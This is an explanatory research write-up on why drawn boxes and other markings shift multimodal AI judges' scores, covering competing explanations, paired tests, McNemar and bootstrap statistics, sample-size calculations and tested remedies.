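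However, this comparison favours boxes. The other changes used the settings that had raised GPT-4.1-mini's score most with the standard prompt. Any part of that increase due to luck wouldn't carry over to the reasoning prompt, so the measured effects of these changes should have shrunk a little, partly hiding any real increase from reasoning.

Even with the reasoning prompt, boxes raised the score by only 0.07 points, tied with the words "Reference Image" for the smallest effect of the seven changes. A black border, which doesn't point to any object, raised it by nearly twice as much. The result that needs explaining may be that boxes didn't raise the score with the standard prompt, when every other change did.

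With the standard prompt, boxes raised GPT-4.1-mini's average for animals by 0.07 points, lowered it for illustrations by 0.12 and left the other two domains about the same. Reasoning may help the judge recognise that a box isn't part of a drawing, and so stop it marking illustrations down. That alone would raise the four-domain average by 0.03 points, over a third of the difference, without inflating any score. This is a guess, because the paper gives no breakdown by domain for the reasoning prompt.

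### The attention explanation

Hwang and colleagues write that the higher scores "may be attributed" to boxes guiding the model's visual attention during its reasoning. This would make the judge reason object by object and so raise the score. They didn't measure attention, which outsiders can't do for an OpenAI model. They also don't report what the judge wrote in its reasoning, which could at least show whether it discussed boxed objects more.

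The explanation also doesn't account for why scores would rise. Most FRAME images are designed to match their instructions poorly. A judge that looks harder at the boxed objects should often notice faults, such as four flamingos instead of three, and lower its score. More attention would raise the score only if the judge had previously overlooked correct objects or if it neglected the faults while concentrating on the objects.

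Attention during written reasoning also cannot explain the largest effects in the FRAME study, where boxes raised GPT-4o's scores by about half a point on average even though it returned only a number. At least one other mechanism must therefore affect GPT-4o's scores, and it might also account for the much smaller rise in GPT-4.1-mini.

Hwang and colleagues cite two 2024 papers as showing that boxes can improve visual attention during reasoning, but neither paper's method draws a box on the image the model receives.

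*Visual Agents as Fast and Slow Thinkers* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes FaST, a system that answers easy questions directly and handles harder ones in stages. When FaST detects that it lacks information, it names the missing objects and their likely locations. It then selects a region of the image, produces a box for the target within that region and, if necessary, outlines the target exactly. Finally, it uses this material as evidence for its answer.

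FaST generates its boxes after reading the question, whereas a co-author drew the FRAME boxes before the judge saw anything. The FaST experiments measure accuracy, how well the outlines fit, and running time. Adding the component that proposes boxes raised accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, from 62.1% to 63.2%. This is evidence that finding the relevant region helps a little, but it doesn't show where the model's attention goes when a box is already on the image.

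The second citation, *Visual CoT* (Shao, Zong and colleagues, 2024), gave its model a crop of the relevant region instead of a drawn box. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, the trained model scored 0.476, compared with 0.244 for LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same input resolution. Some of this gain probably comes from the crop, which makes small print legible, and some from the training, whereas a box drawn around a piano provides neither benefit.

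### Other explanations

A judge might treat a box as a sign that someone, or some software, has already checked the object. Hwang and colleagues raise this possibility when they define the box manipulation, saying that a box may signal that the generator successfully included an object even if its form, number or position is wrong. The judge wouldn't need to pay more attention to what is inside the box, and this could also explain why GPT-4o responded to the boxes without writing any reasoning. For GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning could strengthen the effect if the judge writes that the boxes confirm the three pianos and then bases its score on that sentence.

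Alternatively, the judge could treat the boxes as a list of things to mention. Suppose a FRAME image has the right animal and action but the wrong number and background, and the judge awards five points multiplied by the share of features that match. If it considers all four features, the score is 2.5. If the boxes lead it to write about the animals and omit the background, it finds two matches among three features and gives 3.3. This scoring rule is invented, and a real judge is less mechanical. The score rises because the judge's reasoning leaves out a fault, even if the judge describes everything inside the boxes correctly.

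The judge may write about the boxed objects because it attends to them more, or because the boxes resemble the output of an object detector, which usually comes with a list of objects. Hwang and colleagues' phrase "object-centric reasoning" covers both cases, so evidence that the judge talks more about objects wouldn't show whether attention was the cause.

Boxes can also counteract score inflation. When Chen and colleagues put a number above every shape in a scene, all five models they tested counted more accurately. A box around each flamingo might likewise make a wrong count easier to notice. A small average rise in scores could therefore result from larger rises on some images and falls on others.

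### How much do judges rely on the image?

The attention explanation assumes that a judge's score depends closely on what it sees. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on a different task. The judges were given an image, a question about it and two written answers, and had to choose the answer people preferred. The researchers then removed the image and measured how much accuracy fell. The table shows the results on two benchmarks, after the researchers corrected labels they considered wrong.

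| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without image | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 65.46% | 61.12% | 57.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92% | 64.94% | 56.25% | 53.71% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.28% | 62.46% | 59.46% | 55.44% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21% | 53.32% | 44.76% | 42.63% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% | 59.96% | 48.83% | 46.31% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35% | 65.48% | 56.01% | 54.13% |

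The image never added more than about four points, and two judges did slightly better without it on the first benchmark. Zou and colleagues found that judges tend to choose the more informative answer, meaning the one with more detail and explanation, even when it is wrong. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. In some examples, a judge answered the question correctly when asked directly but still chose the wrong answer as the better one.

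The judges may still use the images to some extent despite these figures, because removing the image could change many individual choices and leave overall accuracy about the same. The image also helped more when the more informative answer was wrong, and these are the cases that most need checking.

The results also don't show how much GPT-4.1-mini relied on the FRAME images. A judge comparing two written answers can often guess which one people preferred without seeing the image, because the answers contain a lot of text about it. A FRAME judge has only an instruction and a picture, so without the picture it has nothing to score. Lee and colleagues report that 26 judges systematically neglected part of their input in tests that included replacing the image with a black one, but those judges were scoring written answers.

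Here too, a judge may identify a fault that has no effect on its decision. If so, a box that helps the judge detect an object won't necessarily make its score more accurate. The judge might even favour boxed images because they look more informative, much as it favours detailed answers, although nobody has tested this.

Zou and colleagues also found that what a judge writes before deciding affects its accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.8%, when the model first wrote a caption for the image, and to 65.1% when it first answered the question itself. Accuracy rose to 75.8% when the model first corrected both candidate answers against the image and combined the corrections into a reference. A general request to think step by step, like the one in the FRAME experiment, doesn't ensure that the judge checks each requested feature, so it could list the objects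 and overlook the rest.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The FRAME experiment used only boxes drawn around important objects. The explanations' predictions differ more clearly for boxes drawn elsewhere. For a picture that should show three black pianos, a correct box would surround a piano, a misplaced box might surround a chair, and an empty box would surround a bare patch of floor.

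| If this explanation is right | Correct box | Misplaced box | Empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box guides attention | Score rises if the judge had overlooked the piano, falls if a closer look reveals a fault | No rise, and perhaps a fall | Little or no effect |
| Box looks like a completed check | Score rises even if the piano is faulty | Score may rise if the judge doesn't check the contents | Same as for a misplaced box |
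| Judge lists boxed objects and neglects the rest | Score rises mainly when the fault is outside the boxes | Judge discusses the chair, with no clear reason for a rise | Little or no effect |
| Any visible change raises the score | Small rise | Same rise | Same rise |
| Chance | No repeatable effect | No repeatable effect | No repeatable effect |

Empty boxes are especially useful for telling these explanations apart. If they raise scores as much as correct ones, the contents of the box don't matter, which would be hard to reconcile with the attention explanation. That would leave two explanations, that the judge treats a box as a sign of a completed check or that it responds to any visible change. Plain lines of the same colour and length that don't enclose anything could distinguish between them. If correct boxes raise scores and empty ones don't, the contents do matter, but several explanations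 would fit. Even a judge that treats boxes as signs of completed checks might disregard a box that is empty.

Varying the number of boxes could also help show how the judge uses them. If an image has only two pianos, a third box on the bare floor should raise the score if the judge counts boxes as confirmed objects, but make the missing piano more obvious if the judge looks inside the box.

The existing FRAME images could provide some evidence. Hwang and colleagues made them by changing chosen features, so they can sort the images by what is wrong with each one. If reasoning makes the judge neglect what is outside the boxes, the rise in scores should be largest on images with the wrong background. If the judge treats boxes as a sign that the objects have already been checked, scores should also rise on images with the wrong number of objects. If boxes mainly improve how well the judge examines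 the objects, scores should fall on images with the wrong number of objects.

The judge's written reasoning would show whether it stops mentioning the background when the image has boxes. It is less useful for checking whether the judge treats a box as proof, because a model may rely on a box without mentioning it, as Balasubramanian and colleagues found with thicker outlines.

Researchers can test whether boxes affect the score through the judge's written reasoning by swapping that reasoning between images. They would save the judge's reasoning for the clean and boxed versions of an image, remove the scores and any mention of boxes, and have the judge score each version with each text. If the boxed image's reasoning raises the clean image's score, the effect passes through what the judge wrote. If the boxed image scores higher than the clean one with either text, the box also affects the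 score directly.

A swap can't show whether attention shaped the reasoning. Testing that requires a judge with public weights, so that researchers can measure attention to the boxed regions and block the increase as the judge writes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the FRAME judges, has public weights, but boxes didn't raise its average score with the standard prompt. Researchers would first have to check whether boxes raise its average score when it reasons.

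## How can an evaluator measure and reduce the effect of markings?

To measure how a box affects a score, an evaluator needs to test the same image with and without it. Comparing marked images with different unmarked ones would obscure the effect, because images differ from one another far more than a box is likely to change any of them.

### A paired test

The test below combines controls that the studies described so far have used separately.

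1. Start from a clean image and save every version of it in the same format. Drawing a box and saving the result as a JPEG recompresses the whole picture, which can change answers by itself.
2. Draw a correct box around an object that matters to the question or instruction.
3. On another copy, draw a placebo box of the same size, colour and line width around something irrelevant. Keep it about as far from the edge as the correct box, because models tend to give the border extra attention.
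4. For a written box, use the clean image and put the coordinates of the correct box in the prompt, in the convention the model learned.
5. Run all four versions with a prompt for a direct answer and again with a prompt for reasoning. The two prompts should otherwise match, so if one includes an example score, the other should too.
6. Run the clean image a second time with each prompt, to see how much the output varies when nothing has changed.

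| Comparison on the same image | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Correct box and clean | Total effect of the box |
| Placebo box and clean | Effect of having a box in the wrong place |
| Correct box and placebo box | Effect of the box's location |
| Written box and clean | Effect of naming the location, with every pixel unchanged |
| Correct box and written box | Effect of drawing the location instead of writing it |
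| Clean with reasoning and clean without | Effect of the reasoning prompt |
| Clean and clean again | Random variation |

Comparing correct boxes with placebo boxes also requires a clean-image baseline. Suppose accuracy is 70% on clean images, 74% with correct boxes and 64% with placebo boxes. The gap between correct and placebo boxes is 10 points, but the correct boxes raise accuracy by only 4 points. The other 6 points come from the placebo boxes lowering it.

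If a box given as written coordinates has no effect, the model may be unable to match the coordinates to a place in the image. An evaluator can check this by asking the model what is at those coordinates.

With a judge model, the evaluator also has to make sure that the box doesn't change the image's quality. Huang and colleagues used other models to check whether a cue had changed the edit. They tested these checkers on re-saved images, which the checkers should not flag, and on images in which the edit had been partly undone or blurred, which they should flag. Their human check was small. Even if nobody finds a problem in 30 examples, the true rate of problems could be as high as about 10%.

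Repeating the clean image is important. The table shows the average absolute change per edit in the judges' ratings for following the instruction, on a scale from 1 to 10. The last two columns show the noise floors that Huang and colleagues calculated for each judge.

| Judge | With a box | Re-saved image | Same image again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.49 | 1.75 | 1.37 |
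| Kimi K2.5 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.17 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Adding a box changed Gemini's ratings by about 1.5 points per edit, but re-saving the image changed them by even more. Still, boxes lowered Gemini's average rating by 0.35 points. Random rises and falls largely cancel out in an average, so a small consistent shift can be visible there even when it can't be seen in any single rating. An evaluator should report both the size of the change per edit and the shift in the average.

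### Testing answers that flip

For questions with right and wrong answers, the useful cases are those where the answer flips. Balasubramanian and colleagues used McNemar's test for this. If $b$ is the number of questions that the model gets right only with the box, and $c$ the number it gets right only without it, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Questions with the same result both times drop out.

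Suppose a model answers 200 questions and adding a box to the images raises its accuracy from 70% to 75%. If 20 answers became right and 10 became wrong, the statistic is 100/30, or 3.3, which is not significant. If 12 became right and 2 became wrong, accuracy rises by the same 5 points, but the statistic is 100/14, or 7.1, which is significant. An exact version of the test is safer with so few changed answers, and it also gives a significant result in the second case (p = 0.013).

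McNemar's test can miss a box that changes many answers. If the box corrects 30 answers and makes 30 others wrong, the statistic is zero. The evaluator would notice this only by comparing the 60 changes with the number that occur when the model runs twice on the clean images.

The paired bootstrap gives a margin of error for the accuracy difference. The evaluator draws 200 questions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each question's results with and without the box together. The evaluator then calculates the difference in accuracy and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. In the example with 20 and 10 flips, it runs from about −0.3 to +10.3 points. With 12 and 2 flips, it runs from about +1.4 to +8.6. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give −3.7 to +13.7 in the first case and hide the difference between the two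 cases.

Feng and colleagues used this method to compare marker styles. They also propose a ratio, the variance of the bootstrapped difference divided by the variance of the accuracy. It measures how often answers flip between right and wrong, but they read a value of 1 or more as a sign that switching markers affects accuracy at least as much as drawing a new set of questions. If a new marker corrects 50 of 400 answers and spoils another 50, and the model is right 60% of the time with either marker, the ratio is about 1.04 even though accuracy hasn't changed.

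Huang and colleagues tested changes in judges' scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the rises with the falls. McNemar's test doesn't apply to these scores because they take many values. Several of the edits share a source image and instruction, and treating related images as independent makes an interval too narrow. The researchers therefore resampled whole groups of related edits when they calculated intervals for agreement with people.

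### Does reasoning change the effect of the box?

This question calls for a difference of differences. For each image $i$,

$$d_i = (r_i^{\text{box}} - r_i^{\text{clean}}) - (s_i^{\text{box}} - s_i^{\text{clean}})$$

where $r$ is the score with reasoning and $s$ the score without it. Here are three invented images:

| Image | Direct, clean | Direct, box | Reasoning, clean | Reasoning, box | $d$ |
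|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | +0.5 |

The average is 0.17 with a standard error of 0.33, so three images are too few to show an effect. Replacing the clean image in the formula with the placebo-box image tests more specifically whether reasoning increases the effect of the box's location, as the attention explanation would predict, or only the effect of having a box at all.

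The interaction that Hwang and colleagues reported for GPT-4.1-mini was 0.08 points. To detect an average of $\delta$ when the values of $d$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of images needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With an assumed $\sigma$ of 0.8, this gives $(2.8 \times 0.8 / 0.08)^2 = 784$ images.

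FRAME has 400 images with boxes. Under the same assumption, that is enough to detect an interaction of about 0.11 points with the same reliability, but a true interaction of 0.08 would reach significance only about half the time. The margin of error on the reported 0.08 would also be about 0.08, so the result would be consistent with any interaction from zero to about 0.16.

The number of images required depends heavily on $\sigma$. It is about 306 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 1,764 if $\sigma$ is 1.2, so it makes sense to estimate $\sigma$ from a small pilot first.

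Scoring each image several times reduces the number of images needed but increases the total number of scores. Suppose a judge's score for the same input varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3. Four scores go into each $d$, so this noise accounts for 0.36 of the total variance of 0.64. Averaging four runs per score cuts the 0.36 to 0.09. This reduces the number of images needed from 784 to about 450, but raises the number of scores from about 3,100 to about 7,200. Repeats are worthwhile mainly when most of the effort goes into drawing boxes by hand.

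The evaluator should also choose the main comparison before looking at the results. With seven independent tests at the 5% significance level, one for each change in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%. Huang and colleagues, who tested 13 cues on several judges, used the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

### Which remedies have been tested?

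| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Remove the markings | Tested on medical questions |
| Publish clean images with coordinates | Advice |
| Average over marker styles | Advice |
| Fix image compression | Advice, based on measured changes in rankings |
| Use larger test sets | Tested, gives narrower intervals |
| Report intervals | Advice |
| Check against human scores | Tested as a way to detect harm |
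| Warn the judge in the prompt | Tested on GPT-4.1-mini, with little effect |
| Have the judge reason first | Tested with text printed on images, small gain |

**Removing markings** is simple when the clean original exists, because the evaluator can give the judge that image instead. Otherwise someone has to erase the marking. Wang and colleagues did this for medical images, and accuracy then fell by about a point on average. Only 200 of the 370 images they tried to repair passed their checks. They recommend leaving a question out when the image can't be edited safely, for example when the giveaway is an implant or a tube that is part of the medical picture.

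In such a test, the answer options may need fixing before the markings do. Wang and colleagues also took 306 questions whose right answer was the longest option and lengthened one or two of the wrong options. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. These were different questions, but the gap suggests that the wording of the options can matter much more than an arrow on the image.

**Clean images with coordinates** let other people redraw the markings in any style. Feng and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish both. They could make VPBench in many styles because the two collections they started from included the points' coordinates. Without coordinates, an outsider can't run most of the paired test, though publishing them doesn't make any model more robust.

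They also recommend **averaging over marker styles**. They say that reporting results across styles and samples makes rankings markedly more stable, but their main evidence compares test sets of different sizes. The average also depends on which styles are included. In their correspondence task, Llama 4 Scout beat Qwen3-VL-8B by 3.1 points with the default marking. Averaged over the default, a blue circle, a larger circle, a smaller label and a label on the left, both models score 53.3%. The smaller label accounts for almost all of that change. Whether it is fair to include that style depends on whether the benchmark is supposed to test reading small labels, so the scores for each style should appear next to the average.

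*SOCO* (2026), a benchmark for matching parts of objects across images, takes the opposite approach. It tested several marker colours and shapes on a smaller set of questions from another collection to find the marker that gave the highest accuracy, and made a red arrow the default. Using separate questions avoids tuning the marker to the test itself, but assumes that the choice will carry over. A marker that models read easily gives a better estimate of how well they match parts, but it gives little information about how well they would handle someone else's markings.

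**Fixing image compression** removes an accidental difference between two evaluations. Feng and colleagues compared the default setting with JPEG quality levels of 70, 80 and 90, and they suggest using a lossless format where possible. They give the same advice for image resolution and numerical precision. But a fixed setting only makes a result repeatable. If two models swap ranks between quality 80 and 90, neither order is correct, and the evaluator should call them tied.

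Confidence intervals help readers judge how far to trust a difference between models' scores. Feng and colleagues suggest treating models as tied when their intervals overlap substantially. This is cautious for models that answered the same questions, because their intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison finds a clear difference. An interval calculated with one marker style reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the choice of marker.

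Comparing model judges' scores with human scores can reveal damage that an average hides. For example, boxes made judges' rankings of edits agree less with people's rankings. Adding a fixed number of points to every boxed image's score can't repair a changed ranking. Ideally, people would score both the boxed and the clean images.

### Making the judge itself more robust

Having the judge reason first may help a little with some distractions. Lee and colleagues ran four closed judges with their built-in reasoning on and off. The table gives their stability measure, where 1 means a score didn't change.

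| Judge | Text on image, reasoning off | Text on image, reasoning on | Other visual changes, off | Other visual changes, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.844 | 0.869 | 0.747 | 0.785 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.873 | 0.875 | 0.787 | 0.801 |

All four models were slightly steadier with reasoning. Sonnet had the largest gain with printed text, equivalent to the score moving by about 0.2 points less for an answer that first got 8 out of 10. Some of that gain may be unrelated to the text, because the measure also counts ordinary variation between runs as instability. Results for open models were mixed, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-30B was slightly less stable against printed text than the standard version (0.874 versus 0.883). None of these tests used boxes, and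 reasoning may even have increased the effect of boxes on GPT-4.1-mini.

A more ambitious option is to train the judge. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how a judge may misperceive an image or adopt the description in the response it is judging. The researchers trained a judge called Perception-Judge to rely more on its own perception. This training might also help a judge that treats a box as proof that an object is correct. But the box is part of what the judge perceives, so the training might have no effect on this problem. An evaluator could use the paired test to check whether it helps.

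For models that answer questions, Li and colleagues' two-pass training reduced the harm from random boxes. But their model was trained on boxes it had chosen itself, so the benefit may not extend to boxes from a user or a benchmark.

### When the marking has to stay

Removing a marking is wrong when the question depends on it. For example, "Which point is closer, A or B?" makes no sense without the points. Wang and colleagues therefore decide for each question whether to remove the markings. The same applies to images scored by a judge model. If someone asks an image generator for a diagram with a red box around the heart, the judge can only check for the box if markings are left in the image.

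When a question refers to a marked point, moving the mark can change the correct answer, so a placebo mark elsewhere no longer works as a control. For the paired test, the evaluator can instead keep the mark in place and vary its style, and use the clean image with written coordinates as the unmarked version.

### Why not just read the reasoning?

Reading a model's chain of thought takes much less work than running every image several times, but it can miss a marking's effect or overstate it. The models that Balasubramanian and colleagues tested hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box, even when it had changed their answers. In Wang and colleagues' medical test, the Qwen3-VL models used the markings in their explanations for 37% of answers, compared with 19% for the GPT-5.4 models, but removing the markings did not reduce the Qwen3-VL models' accuracy any more than the GPT-5.4 models'.

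Sometimes the judge returns only a number, so the evaluator has no reasoning to read. Asking the judge to explain the number would mean testing it under a different prompt.

Wang and colleagues treat a cue in a question as only a possible influence on models' answers until removing it changes those answers. Similarly, if a model mentions a marking in its reasoning, an evaluator can run that image again without the marking. This check is worth running even if the explanation doesn't mention the marking.
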